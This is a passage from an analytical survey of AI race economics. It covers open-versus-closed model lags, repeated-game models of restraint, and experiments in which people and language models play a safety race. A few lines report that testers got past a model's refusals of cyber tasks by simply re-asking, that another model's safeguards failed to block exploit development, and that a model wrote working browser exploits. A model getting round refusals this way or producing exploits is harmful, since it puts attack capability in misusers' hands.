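With a lag of four months, racing can raise a lab's chance of winning the prize from 33 percent to about 40 percent at most. With a lag of twelve months, it can raise that chance to 55 percent. These figures depend on a sensitivity that Gan did not estimate from market data. If the sensitivity is about 0.01, as in the version with a 25 percent risk at full speed, even a twelve-month lead raises a lab's chance of winning only to 36 percent.

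A shorter lag doesn't necessarily slow the race, however. Level labs decide whether to go slightly faster, and the first month of lead is worth 2.5 percent of a lab's payoff whether rivals need four months to copy it or forty. In Gan's equilibrium, this small gain determines how fast every lab goes. A fixed four-month lag would therefore leave three level labs racing at the same speed as before, although none could get far ahead.

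Gradual leakage has a stronger effect because it shrinks small leads too. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, a companion paper about two countries, Gan (2026) has the follower close 10.6 percent of the capability gap each month by copying. If two labs otherwise advanced equally fast, copying at this rate would halve a lead in six and a half months. Only about 15 percent of a lead gained at the start of an 18-month takeoff period would remain at the end, so labs would have little reason to hurry early on.

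### How much time a careful leader has

A leader that stops to work on safety can wait until its rival catches up without losing its position. Similarly, in the second of Fudenberg and Koh's models, a pacing leader advances to a chosen distance beyond what safety research can handle, then pauses until either safety or its rival catches up.

Gan's companion paper calculates how long the rival takes. The follower's speed is

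a + δG,

where a is the speed of its own research, G is the capability gap, and δ is the share of the gap it closes each month through diffusion. If the leader stops completely, the follower draws level after

ln(1 + δG/a)/δ

months. A follower that was keeping pace with the leader slows down as it gets closer, because there is less left to copy, and it has to cover the last part of the gap mostly through its own research.

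Suppose the follower is six months behind when the leader stops. If the follower does all its own research, it catches up in six months. If half of its progress comes from diffusion, it takes 8.3 months, and if 80 percent does, it takes about 12. A rival that mostly copies is therefore less of a threat to a careful leader than one that is just as many months behind but can advance alone. This comparison holds the lead constant in months. If the capability gap and the follower's own research are held constant instead, faster diffusion always gives the leader less time.

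Gan takes two judgments from AI Futures Project's policy proposal, the six-month lag and a catch-up time of 12 months, and works out what they imply. In a version of the model with growing computing power, diffusion has to supply 81 percent of the follower's initial progress to fit these numbers. Nobody has measured this share directly. If the follower had as much computing power as the leader, it would catch up in 4.4 months instead of 12. This probably resembles competition between the leading American companies more closely than competition between the United States and China, where computing power is less equal.

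Losing lead time can raise the risk of catastrophe. In this calibration, the global risk is 80 percent when both countries race at full speed. It falls to 29 percent if the leader alone pauses for 12 months and continues its safety research. A leader whose rival catches up in 4.4 months can't pause for 12 months without being overtaken.

The leader can also slow down instead of stopping. The follower can't pass it as long as the leader advances at least as fast as the follower could through its own research. At the same level of capability and on the same date, the follower's own research runs at 13 percent of the leader's full speed. The leader can match this with 0.86 percent of its computing power instead of the usual 50 percent, because research speed in this model rises only with the square root of computing power. A leader that uses only 0.5 percent of its computing power for capability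 research and 25 percent for safety falls behind after about 20 months. Even a slowdown that keeps the leader ahead usually narrows its lead, which leaves less time for a complete stop later.

### More developers who can cause a catastrophe

The fall in risk from 80 to 29 percent assumes that whichever country completes the takeoff period first ends the danger from both, for example by using its AI to defend against the other's. If each country instead remains dangerous until it completes its own takeoff, restraint reduces the risk much less. Even if both countries pause for 24 months, the risk is 79 percent under this assumption, compared with 7 percent under the first, because the follower still has to finish its own dangerous development.

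In Fudenberg and Koh's *Racing to Ruin*, a trailing firm adds no danger. This is most plausible for accidents caused by technology that nobody has built before, and then only if the follower takes precautions similar to the leader's. It is less plausible for misuse, since every additional developer that releases a dangerous capability gives more people access to it.

Misuse is already a practical concern in computer security. In October 2026, *Open-weight models*, Epoch AI's list of its research on such models, included a test of GLM-5.3, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai. Given Firefox security fixes that were public but had not yet reached users, the model produced working attacks for roughly $1,000 each. According to an earlier item on the list, models small enough to run on consumer hardware catch up to frontier models within a year.

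Diffusion also gives defenders better tools. According to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, the model-sharing platform Hugging Face used an earlier GLM model to help defend itself when OpenAI's agents broke into its systems. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that a system that stops one attack can stop millions more. Papadatos, a critic quoted in the article, says this is overstated because attackers can change tactics in a week and a hospital can't.

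### Measuring the lag

The most systematic measurements compare open-weight models with closed ones, which people can use only through the developer. These comparisons don't show whether an open-weight developer copied a closed model, read about the method or discovered it independently.

Epoch AI found that open-weight models lagged behind the world's best by an average of four months between January and late May 2026. For each day in that period, the researchers took the open-weight model with the highest score on the Epoch Capabilities Index and looked for the most recent date on which the world's best model was not significantly better. To allow for uncertainty in the scores, they recalculated the index many times from random samples of the benchmark results. An open model counted as having caught up if it scored higher than the earlier model in at least 5 percent of these recalculations.

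The four-month lag is better understood as the time until an open model might plausibly be as good as the closed model it is compared with, which is a lenient test. If the open model has to score higher than the closed one, the lag grows to six months. The average difference in scores was 8 points, about the distance between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. The top score has been rising by 14 points a year, and at that rate closing the gap would take almost seven months.

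AISI measured the lag in cyber capabilities in two ways. The first was a set of 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program or breaking a code. They ranged from tasks suitable for a technically skilled beginner to ones that needed an expert with ten or more years of experience. Each model had five attempts at every task. GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex, both released four months earlier. DeepSeek's V4-Pro matched a model released five months before it.

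The second test was a 32-step simulated attack on a company network, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. Over ten attempts, GLM-5.2 got about as far as Claude Opus 4.5, a model almost seven months older. AISI gives this result less weight because it comes from a small number of simulated networks, and because a model may get stuck through poor long-term planning rather than a lack of cyber skill. For open-weight models released between January and September 2025, AISI had measured a lag of six to ten months. The lag in the simulated attack was within that range, and the lag on the short tasks was shorter.

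Other measurements fall in a similar range. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026), a software analysis, uses a different combined index and puts GLM-5.2 at 3.4 months behind. Epoch AI has also tested how well models reason about photos of furniture assembly and published a separate index for cyber capabilities.

| Measurement | What it compares | Lag (months) |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | Combined index, since January 2023 | 3 |
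| Epoch AI, May 2026 | Combined index, since January 2026 | 4 |
| yaroslavvb, June 2026 | Another combined index, GLM-5.2 only | 3.4 |
| AISI, July 2026 | Short cyber tasks | 4 to 5 |
| AISI, July 2026 | Simulated network attack, GLM-5.2 only | almost 7 |
| Epoch AI, September 2026 | Furniture assembly | about 7 |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Cyber index | 6 to 7 |

The table doesn't clearly show whether the lag is getting shorter. Epoch's general figure rose slightly between 2025 and 2026, while AISI's cyber figure fell. Over a longer period the lag has probably shrunk. *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?* finds that open developers needed more than a year to match GPT-4. DeepSeek's R1 came only four months after a preview of OpenAI's o1, although it did not fully catch up.

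### What the measurements leave out

The largest omission is internal models. Epoch notes that the top closed labs sometimes keep their strongest models to themselves, whether out of caution or for business reasons, and outsiders cannot include unreleased models in an index. Suppose a lab uses a new model internally for three months before releasing it, and an open developer matches it four months after the release. The measured lag is four months, but the lab had the capability to itself for seven. With Gan's contest sensitivity, a seven-month lead gives a lab a 46 percent chance of the prize instead of 40 percent.

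In a variant of their second model, Fudenberg and Koh assume that a firm's internal capabilities become visible, profitable and dangerous only after a deployment lag. A longer lag lets a firm build a larger lead before its rival can respond, which makes holding back harder to sustain.

The measured gap also depends on the choice of tests. Developers can tune their models to do well on public benchmarks, and Epoch suspects that open-weight developers do this more aggressively. *How far behind are open models?* compares public benchmarks with private ones and finds that the public ones understate the gap by almost a factor of two. Epoch's estimate of four months would then become nearly eight. But private benchmarks may overstate the gap, because testers often run open models through outside hosting companies, whose versions may perform worse than the originals.

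A lag can only be measured for capabilities that someone has already matched. In the data behind yaroslavvb's 3.4-month figure, GLM-5.2 scored 51, while the best closed model at the time scored 60. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, concluded that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model for cyber tasks when it came out, but significantly weaker than the best closed American models. AISI warns that its results don't predict how soon open models will match the large jumps that Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 made in April 2026.

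The leader's nearest rivals are usually other closed labs, not open-weight developers. The lead on Epoch's general index has often changed hands within weeks, mostly between closed models. A leading company may therefore have only weeks before another closed lab catches up, and several months before anyone can download an equivalent model. The weeks matter more for commercial competition, and the months for how many people can misuse a capability. AISI treats those months as preparation time for defenders who can already use the best closed models.

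### Safety findings that rivals can use for free

Safety research spreads too, and fast diffusion is useful once someone has made a finding. The difficulty is funding the research. Suppose three labs are each worth $100 billion, and a catastrophe at any of them would destroy all three. One lab could develop a method that lowers the probability of a catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points at each lab that uses it.

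- If the lab keeps the method secret, it gains $100 million in expected value.
- If it publishes the method and all three labs use it, it gains $300 million.
- The three labs together gain $900 million.

The lab has a good reason to publish the method, whereas publishing a capability finding would give away its lead. But it would pay at most $300 million for research worth $900 million to the industry, and it might not pay even that if it expects another lab to do the work. No lab in this example gains anything from being ahead, so the underinvestment would exist without a race. People outside the industry would also benefit from the method, so the optimal spending is higher for society than for the industry.

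Ideas that others can copy are a public good, something that many can use at once and that its producer can't easily charge for. *Position* (2025), a paper on open models, cites the economist Kenneth Arrow's 1962 argument that private actors invest too little in such ideas. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) applies this argument to AI safety. Economists find that intangible assets, such as algorithms, benefit other firms more often than other assets do, and safety research consists mostly of intangible assets. It also has large fixed costs that a company must pay before it knows whether the work will succeed. The paper describes a strong suspicion that labs do too little exploratory safety research as a result, but it doesn't measure the shortfall.

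One remedy is to make the labs fund safety research together. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* suggests that compulsory insurance could do this if the labs jointly owned the insurer, since their premiums would then help pay for research that benefits them all. *Enabling Frontier Lab Coordination to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) proposes voluntary steps, including sharing incident reports, safety techniques and computing power for tests. In 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran its own internal safety tests on the other's public models, so each benefited from tests the other had already paid for without giving away its most advanced models.

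*Position* would go further and require leading labs to release small "analog" versions of their models, so that outside researchers could develop safety methods that also work on the large ones. It estimates that this would take a lab little more than one extra distillation run. The paper also expects the releases to speed up innovation, but in a race they could also help rivals improve their capabilities.

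Shared safety findings also help only if rivals apply them. A lab can read about a safeguard for free, but it needs staff and computing power to build it into a model and test it. A developer that catches up in capability may not make this effort. DeepSeek's V4-Pro occasionally refused AISI's cyber tasks, but testers got around the refusals by asking again a few times. The Decoder reports that Kimi K3's safeguards did not block exploit development or offensive cyber operations at all in a joint test by AISI and CAISI.

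## Repeated play and mutual restraint

The leading AI companies compete over successive generations of AI models, and each can see what its rivals have released. A company can therefore adjust its caution to its rivals', which no team can do in the 2013 race model of Armstrong and colleagues. Economists study such situations as repeated games, in which the threat of future retaliation can sustain restraint that would fail in a single contest.

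### How retaliation can keep rivals careful

Suppose two labs decide every year whether to be careful or to race. If both are careful, each earns $3 billion that year. If both race, each earns $1 billion. If only one races, it earns $5 billion and the careful lab earns nothing. Each lab earns more by racing, whatever the other does, but both earn less when both race than when both are careful. Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma, and if the labs play for only one year, the only equilibrium is for both to race.

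When the labs repeat the game every year, they can follow a rule called a grim trigger. Each lab stays careful as long as both have always been careful, and races forever after the first violation. Let δ be the value today of a dollar that arrives next year.

- A lab that stays careful earns 3 every year, which is worth 3/(1 − δ).
- A lab that breaks the truce earns 5 now and 1 in every later year, which is worth 5 + δ/(1 − δ).

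Staying careful is at least as good as breaking the truce when δ is 1/2 or more. At δ = 0.9, for example, staying careful is worth $30 billion and breaking the truce is worth $14 billion. If a lab needs two years to notice that its rival is racing, the rival earns $5 billion twice, and the threshold for δ rises to 0.71.

The truce fails if both labs know when the game will end. In the last year, neither can be punished later for racing, so both race. The year before, each knows that the other will race next year anyway, so the threat of retaliation doesn't deter racing then either, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier year. An uncertain ending avoids this problem. If there is a 20 percent chance each year that the game stops, the analysis stays the same except that 0.8δ replaces δ.

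A risk of catastrophe can weaken or strengthen the truce, depending on what causes it. If the risk is the same whatever the labs do, they value the future less, so the threat of future racing deters them less. At δ = 0.6 the labs can normally stay careful, but a 20 percent chance of catastrophe every year lowers the effective value to 0.48, and the truce fails. If the 20 percent risk exists only in years when at least one lab races, a lab that breaks the truce may lose its whole future at once, and the racing that follows could end in disaster at any time. The labs can then stay careful at any δ above about 0.46, so restraint is slightly easier than it would be without the risk.

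The threat also has to be credible, because a lab that punishes its rival by racing may endanger itself. In this example the lab would still race, since the rival's racing already creates the whole risk, and stopping alone would cost the lab $1 billion a year without reducing that risk. If stopping alone could remove most of the danger, the lab might prefer not to punish a violation, and the threat would do little to deter the rival.

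### Why AI development is not a plain repeated game

In the example, every year starts from the same position, but in AI development a lab that races for a year keeps the capability it has gained, so its rival has to retaliate from behind. A lab can therefore gain from a violation even if the punishment follows quickly and lasts forever. Profits also grow as the technology improves, so the temptation to race may be much larger in five years than it is today.

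A catastrophe also ends play, so nobody can punish a lab afterward. Tan makes this point by comparing the AI race to nuclear deterrence. Suppose a country's first strike has an even chance of destroying the enemy's arsenal. Attacking lowers the country's payoff by 1, and if the strike fails, retaliation lowers it by a further D. Striking first is then worthwhile only if a successful strike is worth more than 2 + D, so doubling D nearly doubles the prize needed to justify an attack. In Tan's AI race, D has no such effect, because each player expects its rival to deploy anyway.

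Firms that can watch each other need not expect this. The question is whether two profit-seeking firms could then sustain restraint, even though leads build up over time and a catastrophe cannot be undone.

### Two firms that can change speed

Fudenberg and Koh study this question in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, a working paper from September 2026. It is pure theory with illustrative numbers, like their earlier *Racing to Ruin*, where a firm that stopped could never start again. Here, firms can pause and resume. The model works as follows:

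- **Speed.** At every moment, each firm chooses a development speed between 0, a pause, and 1, racing. Its capability A is the sum of its past progress. Development itself costs nothing.
- **Safety.** The level of capability that safety research can handle rises at a constant rate g, which is between 0 and 1.
- **Hazard.** There is no danger while the frontier is at or below this safety level. Above it, a catastrophe can happen at any time, and the hazard stays the same or grows with the distance.
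- **Profit.** Firm 1 earns a flow profit of exp(αA₁ − βA₂), where α is larger than β. Its own progress raises its profit, its rival's progress lowers it, and equal progress by both makes both richer.
- **Catastrophe.** It permanently ends both firms' profits.

A pause doesn't end the danger immediately, because models that are already too capable stay dangerous until safety research catches up.

In this example, α = 2, β = 1, g = 0.5 and the discount rate is 3. One unit of time can be read as ten years. A firm developing at full speed raises its own profit by 22 percent a year and lowers a rival's by almost 10 percent. Safety research advances half as fast as a firm at full speed.

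### Three regimes

Start with both firms exactly at the safety level, and let the hazard have a constant value λ whenever the frontier is above it. Pacing means developing at speed g, which keeps the frontier at the safety level and carries no risk. If both firms race instead, each gains extra capability at a rate of 1 − g, and the profit of each grows faster by

(1 − g)(α − β) = 0.5.

In return, they accept the hazard. A hazard lowers the value of future profits just as a discount rate does, so the firms can compare the two directly. Both firms do better by pacing if λ is above 0.5, or 5 percent a year.

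Now suppose that one firm is slightly ahead and expects its rival to race whatever happens. If it slows to speed g, its own profit grows more slowly by

(1 − g)α = 1.0,

while its rival's progress hurts it as much as before. It avoids the hazard only until the rival catches up. Slowing down alone is therefore worthwhile only if λ is above 1.0, or 10 percent a year.

These two cutoffs divide the model into three regimes. The table shows how much each path is worth to a firm, in years of its current profit.

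| Hazard above the safety level (% a year) | Both pace | Both race | What can be an equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4.0 | 4.3 | Racing |
| 5 | 4.0 | 4.0 | Racing or pacing |
| 7.5 | 4.0 | 3.6 | Racing or pacing |
| 9 | 4.0 | 3.4 | Racing or pacing |
| 15 | 4.0 | 2.9 | Pacing |

If the hazard rises with distance instead of staying constant, Fudenberg and Koh use an effective hazard, the constant hazard that would make racing from the safety level equally valuable. The cutoffs stay the same.

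When risk is below the lower cutoff, racing is worth more to both firms than pacing. Neither firm can hold the other to a slow pace, because a firm that races gets at least the value of mutual racing whatever its rival does. If the rival lags behind, the racing firm faces the same danger and has more customers. The firms wouldn't choose to pace together either, so by their own standard they don't underinvest in safety by racing. Society might disagree, since a hazard of 3 percent a year adds up to a 26 percent chance of catastrophe over ten years.

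Fudenberg and Koh also prove a stronger result, that the firms race forever in every equilibrium, including those in which they remember and punish past behaviour. The proof requires the firms to discount the future heavily. With α = 2 and β = 1, the discount rate and the effective hazard must add up to more than 5, so the proof doesn't cover the example, where the discount rate is 3.

When risk is above the upper cutoff, pacing is still an equilibrium, but unconditional racing by both firms no longer is, because a firm with a small lead would gain by slowing down for a while even if its rival never did.

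When risk is intermediate, between the cutoffs, both firms do better if both pace, but each does best to race if it expects the other to race. Racing in this range is underinvestment in safety, because the firms would choose to pace if they decided jointly.

The distance between the cutoffs is

(1 − g)α − (1 − g)(α − β) = (1 − g)β.

When both firms slow down, each gives up some of its own growth but also avoids some of the harm from its rival's growth. A firm that slows down alone does not get this benefit. The difference is β, the harm that a rival's progress does to a firm's profit. The interval between the two cutoffs, in which firms can get stuck in a race they both dislike, therefore comes entirely from business stealing and would disappear if β were 0.

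Both cutoffs are proportional to how quickly development raises profits. If full-speed development doubled a firm's profit every year, with g still at 0.5, the firm would slow down alone only if the hazard exceeded about 35 percent a year. Faster safety research lowers both cutoffs because pacing then sacrifices less growth. At g = 0.8, they fall from 5 and 10 percent a year to 2 and 4 percent.

### What a leader gains by slowing down

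Fudenberg and Koh describe a pacing strategy that requires no memory. A firm that is behind races until it catches up. The leader may go some distance beyond the safety level, but then pauses until either safety or its rival catches up. Once the firms are level with each other, both pause if they are moderately above the safety level and pace once they are at that level.

In their main example, the effective hazard is 9 percent a year on the ten-year scale. The leader is on the safety level and one year of full-speed development ahead of its rival. If it slows to speed g, the rival needs two years to draw level, and there is no danger during that time. The value of slowing down depends on what the rival does next:

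- If the rival then paces too, slowing down is worth 3.7 years of current profit to the leader.
- If the rival keeps racing and the leader has to resume, it is worth 3.40.
- If the leader never slows down, it gets 3.45.

The leader should slow down if it thinks there is at least about a one in six chance that the rival will pace after catching up, because it loses little if it is wrong about the rival and gains more if it is right. This is more hopeful than the prisoner's dilemma, in which being careful is always the worse choice in a single round. Roussel and colleagues find a similar problem of trust between two states that choose only once.

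Restraint has to start before the frontier is far beyond the safety level. With a constant hazard of 9 percent a year, two evenly matched firms pause together only if safety research can catch up in less than about 15 months. If it would take longer, they prefer to keep growing because a pause would leave them exposed to the same hazard for too long.

### When the threat of a race works

Firms that remember past play can also use a grim trigger, pacing as long as both have paced and racing forever once either has raced. Fudenberg and Koh prove that this sustains permanent pacing exactly when each firm values pacing at least as highly as mutual racing at every later level of capability. In the example, this condition again gives the lower cutoff of 5 percent a year. The proof assumes that the hazard never exceeds the upper cutoff of 10 percent a year, because above it racing might not be a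 credible punishment. But firms facing a higher effective hazard would keep pacing without the threat.

This condition is weaker than the one in the prisoner's dilemma, where the labs had to value the future enough to resist a year of extra profit. Here each firm can see and respond to the other's speed immediately, so a violator has no time to build a lead. But the condition must hold at every future stage. If both firms would prefer racing once AI reaches some distant level, they cannot pace permanently.

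In the variant with a deployment lag, where rivals see a firm's progress only once it releases its models, a violator does have time. A firm that starts racing in secret keeps half of the lag as a permanent lead, since it advances twice as fast as its pacing rival. The longest lag at which pacing can last depends on the hazard:

| Hazard above the safety level (% a year) | Longest lag |
|---|---|
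| 5.5 | 5 months |
| 7.5 | 2.7 years |
| 9 | 6 years |
| 10 or more | any |

Restraint is fragile just above the lower cutoff, where the firms only slightly prefer pacing and even a short head start outweighs the threat. At higher hazards, a violator gains little from a lead that a catastrophe may soon destroy. The lags in this example are long because development raises profits slowly. If everything happened ten times as fast, including the growth of profits and the arrival of danger, a lag of 2.7 years would shrink to about three months.

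*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), a paper on using AI chips to verify agreements, treats detection similarly. In its model, the first state to break an agreement wins the resulting race with a probability that depends on how quickly others notice. If they notice quickly, that state's odds may be close to even. Suppose that winning is worth twice as much as keeping the agreement, and that losing and catastrophe are both worth nothing. Breaking the agreement is then never worthwhile at even odds, but with a 90 percent chance of winning, it is worthwhile unless the risk of catastrophe is at least 44 percent.

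These results differ from those of the 2013 model, in which more information makes the race more dangerous, because the competitors learn different things and can still react to them. In the 2013 model, teams learn each other's capabilities before making a single, final choice. A leader learns how few precautions it needs to give up to stay ahead, and close rivals learn that a small cut in precautions could decide the race. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, firms learn what their rivals are doing while they can still respond, so a firm that speeds up gains less and a firm that slows down can be confident that others are doing the same. Fudenberg and Koh therefore suggest that firms could benefit from committing to reveal their internal progress, for example through evaluators who work inside the companies. Such disclosure might both encourage restraint and make the race more dangerous,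 because a report that a rival has kept its promise also shows how close behind that rival is.

### Limits of the model

The result depends on there being only two firms. With three, a leader that waits for one rival may be overtaken by another, and a firm that sees faster progress has to work out whom to punish. Fudenberg and Koh also take the rate of safety progress as given, so firms in the model can't make faster development acceptable by spending more on safety, or slow safety progress by neglecting it.

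The firms in the model count a catastrophe only as lost profit and ignore harm to anyone else, including their own managers and employees. Fudenberg and Koh point out that pacing would be easier to sustain if firms cared about wider losses, so this assumption biases the model against restraint. The main version also assumes that firms can observe each other's speed perfectly, which has the opposite effect.

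Cooperation between the firms also doesn't guarantee safety for the public. Fudenberg and Koh find that if firms are patient enough, there is an equilibrium that gives both of them more than pacing does. In it, firms take turns developing beyond the safety level, and each accepts the danger during its rival's turn because it expects a turn of its own. Repeated play can therefore help firms share the profits from a risk as well as avoid it.

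Between the cutoffs, the model doesn't predict which equilibrium the firms will reach. Two industries with identical technology, profits and risks could end up with one racing and the other pacing, depending only on what the firms in each expect of each other.

### One careful lab

Gan is more pessimistic about a single lab's restraint. In the illustrative baseline of his working paper, three racing labs each spend 50 percent of their computing power on capability research and run a 75 percent risk of catastrophe. The table shows what happens when one lab commits to a lower share and the others adjust, and what happens when a rule holds all three to that share.

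| Careful lab's research share (%) | Rivals' research share (%) | Risk with one careful lab (%) | Risk if all three follow the rule (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.06 | 35 | 57 | 6 |
| 5 | 44 | 65 | 40 |
| 10 | 46 | 68 | 52 |

Even when one lab almost stops its capability research, it achieves only 27 percent of what the common rule would. Most of this comes from the lab no longer causing danger itself. If its rivals had stayed at 50 percent, the risk would have fallen to 61 percent, so their response lowers it by only about four more percentage points.

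The careful lab's chance of winning the prize falls from 33 percent to about 1 percent, and its expected payoff falls by roughly a fifth, although everyone is safer. Under the common rule, its expected payoff would more than triple.

When one lab slows down, its rivals don't always do the same. Each rival now has a better chance of the prize, so it has more to lose in a catastrophe, which is a reason for caution. But in a field of several labs, a further head start would also raise its odds by more than before, which is a reason to hurry. For small changes, Gan finds that rivals slow down only if the prize is more than N(N − 2) times the value that every surviving lab receives, where N is the number of labs. With three labs the threshold is 3, which is exactly the ratio Gan assumes, so a slight slowdown by one lab has no effect on the others. With four labs the threshold is 8, so at the same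 ratio the others would speed up.

A leader's pause does more in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* than in Gan's model, for two reasons. First, the hazard in the former depends only on the most advanced firm, so a leader that stops at the safety level removes all of the danger until its rival catches up. In Gan's model, each lab's development is a separate source of danger, so the danger from the other two remains when one stops. Second, the leader's rival in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* can see the pause and respond by pacing, whereas Gan's labs choose a permanent research share and so cannot reward restraint later.

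Which model is closer to reality depends partly on who shows restraint. In the Fudenberg and Koh model, if a firm that is behind or level slows down, the frontier still advances and the danger stays the same. A leader's slowdown protects everyone only while its lead lasts. At g = 0.5, a company that is one month ahead can provide two months of safety. The leader on public benchmarks has often changed within weeks, so one company could not gain much time unless its rivals then slowed down too.

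### People in a repeated race

Neither theory shows how people behave when they can watch a rival and respond. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) tested this online in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*. They recruited 471 people, of whom 340 completed the experiment, and matched them in pairs as companies in a technology race. In each round, both players chose Safe or Unsafe development without knowing the other's choice, then saw the result.

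A Safe move advanced a company by 1 step and an Unsafe move by 1.5 steps. Participants also earned a small amount of experimental currency in each round: 1 each if both played Safe, 2 each if both played Unsafe, and 2.4 for Unsafe and 0.6 for Safe if they chose differently. The race lasted at least five rounds, after which every round had a 20 percent chance of being the last. The company ahead at the end won 100, worth £2, and tied companies split the prize.

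Playing Unsafe put participants at risk of a setback only if they won or tied, and a setback wiped out all their earnings from the race. Someone who always played Unsafe faced the maximum risk, which was 10, 60 or 90 percent depending on the group, and someone who did so half the time faced half that risk. The table compares average earnings under fixed strategies with what participants did from the second round on.

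| Maximum risk (%) | Both always Safe | Both always Unsafe | Always Unsafe against always Safe | Unsafe moves observed (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 59 | 61 | 109 | 64 |
| 60 | 59 | 27 | 49 | 56 |
| 90 | 59 | 7 | 12 | 56 |

When the maximum risk was 10 percent, participants earned slightly more if both always played Unsafe than if both always played Safe, so they had no reason to regret a race. At 60 and 90 percent, they earned far more through mutual restraint, but it was easy to exploit. In a nine-round race, a single Unsafe move is enough to beat a rival who always plays Safe. Even in the 90 percent group, that move carries a risk of only 10 percent and raises expected earnings from 59 to about 99. A small lead persists, as in the Fudenberg and Koh model, but here it decides who gets the whole prize.

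The data supported neither of the two main predictions that Fernández Domingos and Han had preregistered. Participants were no more careful at a maximum risk of 90 percent than at 60 percent. Their willingness to take risks, measured earlier with a choice between gambles, didn't predict how often they played Unsafe. Participants in a 10 percent group, added later, played Unsafe somewhat more often. People therefore responded to the danger much less than the payoffs would justify.

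Participants responded more to each other. After controlling for a participant's own last move and position, the odds of playing Unsafe were about 2.4 times as high after a rival's Unsafe move as after a Safe one. This resembles the retaliation that sustains cooperation in theory. But retaliation can also spread unsafe play, since one Unsafe move makes the next more likely. Participants in every group played Unsafe more than half the time.

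The evidence for the claim in the paper's title is weaker. When both participants had just played Safe, the one further ahead was less likely to play Unsafe, but this result was barely statistically significant and disappeared when the analysis left out first-round choices. But the estimates suggest that after playing Unsafe themselves, participants who were ahead were more likely to do so again. Fernández Domingos and Han looked for these patterns only after their main predictions had failed, and they caution that the associations don't establish causes.

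The experiment also leaves out the danger that matters most in the theory, a catastrophe that harms both players. A setback harmed only the winner, so participants could not destroy each other's earnings, and careful participants protected only themselves. A loser who had played Unsafe throughout faced no risk. A version in which either player's Unsafe moves could end the game for both would more closely test whether fear of a catastrophe supports restraint.

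### Language models in the same race

Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, had AI language models play the same game. Each of seven models played two-player races against copies of itself, and the researchers compared 60 sequences of moves per model with 340 from the human experiment. Over the first five rounds, the share of Unsafe moves ranged from 17 to 83 percent:

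| Player | Unsafe moves (%) |
|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 17 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 22 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 33 |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 54 |
| Humans | 56 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 73 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 83 |

Players with similar averages can behave very differently. GPT-5.4-nano played Unsafe about as often as people did, but its moves depended much less on what its opponent had just done. Claude Opus 5 responded to danger much more sharply than people did, playing Unsafe almost always at a maximum risk of 10 percent and almost never at 90 percent. Pham and colleagues clustered the sequences of moves and found eleven common patterns, though 13 percent of the sequences, including about half of GPT-5.4-nano's, fitted none of them. All eleven occurred among the human players, while GPT-5-nano and the two Claude models kept almost entirely to two or three.

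Describing a company's executive in the prompt as willing to take risks, rather than averse to them, raised the share of Unsafe moves by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model. A model's behaviour in this game is therefore poor evidence of a stable attitude to risk.

It is also unclear how well the models understood the race. Pham and colleagues tested an older and smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B, with questions about the game. It correctly answered 97 percent of questions about the rules, but only 22 percent about the next state of the race and 17 percent about expected payoffs. They did not report the same test for the seven models in the comparison, which may do better.

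In small trials with three, four and five players, GPT-5-nano played Unsafe 16, 27 and 22 percent of the time, and GPT-5.4-nano played it 84, 87 and 84 percent of the time. Neither model's rate rose steadily with group size. Adding players also changed the payoffs and the length of the prompt, so these trials can't isolate the effect of an extra rival.

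## More rivals and closer rivals

Several companies compete at the frontier of AI, and on public benchmarks the leaders are often only weeks apart. The 2013 model of Armstrong and colleagues predicts that having more rivals and having closer rivals both lower safety. When every team knows every team's capability, the leader's safety equals its lead over the second-best team divided by the prize spread e, however many teams there are. Extra teams matter only because they tend to shrink that lead, so a newcomer too weak to come second has no effect. With capabilities between 0 and 1, the average lead falls from 1/3 with two teams to 1/6 with five.

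In that model, a new team adds only a randomly assigned capability. A real newcomer may bring new money and chips or take them from existing companies, and it may also be another place where a catastrophe could start. Whether more rivals mean less safety depends on which of these effects a model includes.

### One pool of resources, more firms

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, a 2026 working paper by Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, models firms racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do a wide range of cognitive tasks at least as well as people. Each firm divides scarce resources between speed, which improves its chance of being first, and safety, which lowers the risk of what the paper calls "doom" but delays AGI. The model still has a finish line, since the firms compete to reach AGI first.

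Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that splitting a fixed pool of resources among more firms shifts more of it toward speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to be catastrophic. They also find that a firm expects to gain from building AGI if the number of firms is below a critical level, but above that level it expects to lose and races anyway. Dziuda told UChicago Harris (2026), the policy school where she teaches, that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it took part, so it may as well take part and hope to win.

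A much simpler example, with invented numbers, shows how such a cutoff can arise. Each of n equal firms puts a share x of its resources into speed and the rest into safety. Its chance of winning is its share of the industry's total speed. If the winner put x into speed, its AI causes a catastrophe with probability d = 0.4√x. A safe win gives the winner a payoff of 1 and the others 0, and a catastrophe gives every firm −4.

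Suppose all firms are level and one considers raising its speed by 1 percent.

- Its chance of winning, 1/n, rises by (1 − 1/n) percent. Winning instead of losing is worth 1 − d, because the firm would suffer from a catastrophe in either case.
- If it wins, a catastrophe is now half a percent more likely than before. That would cost the firm 5, the lost prize of 1 plus the harm of 4.

In equilibrium the gain and the cost are equal, which gives

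(1 − 1/n)(1 − d) = 2.5d.

| Firms | Resources put into speed (%) | Catastrophe (%) | Value of winning | Value of a rival's win |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 17 | 17 | +0.17 | −0.67 |
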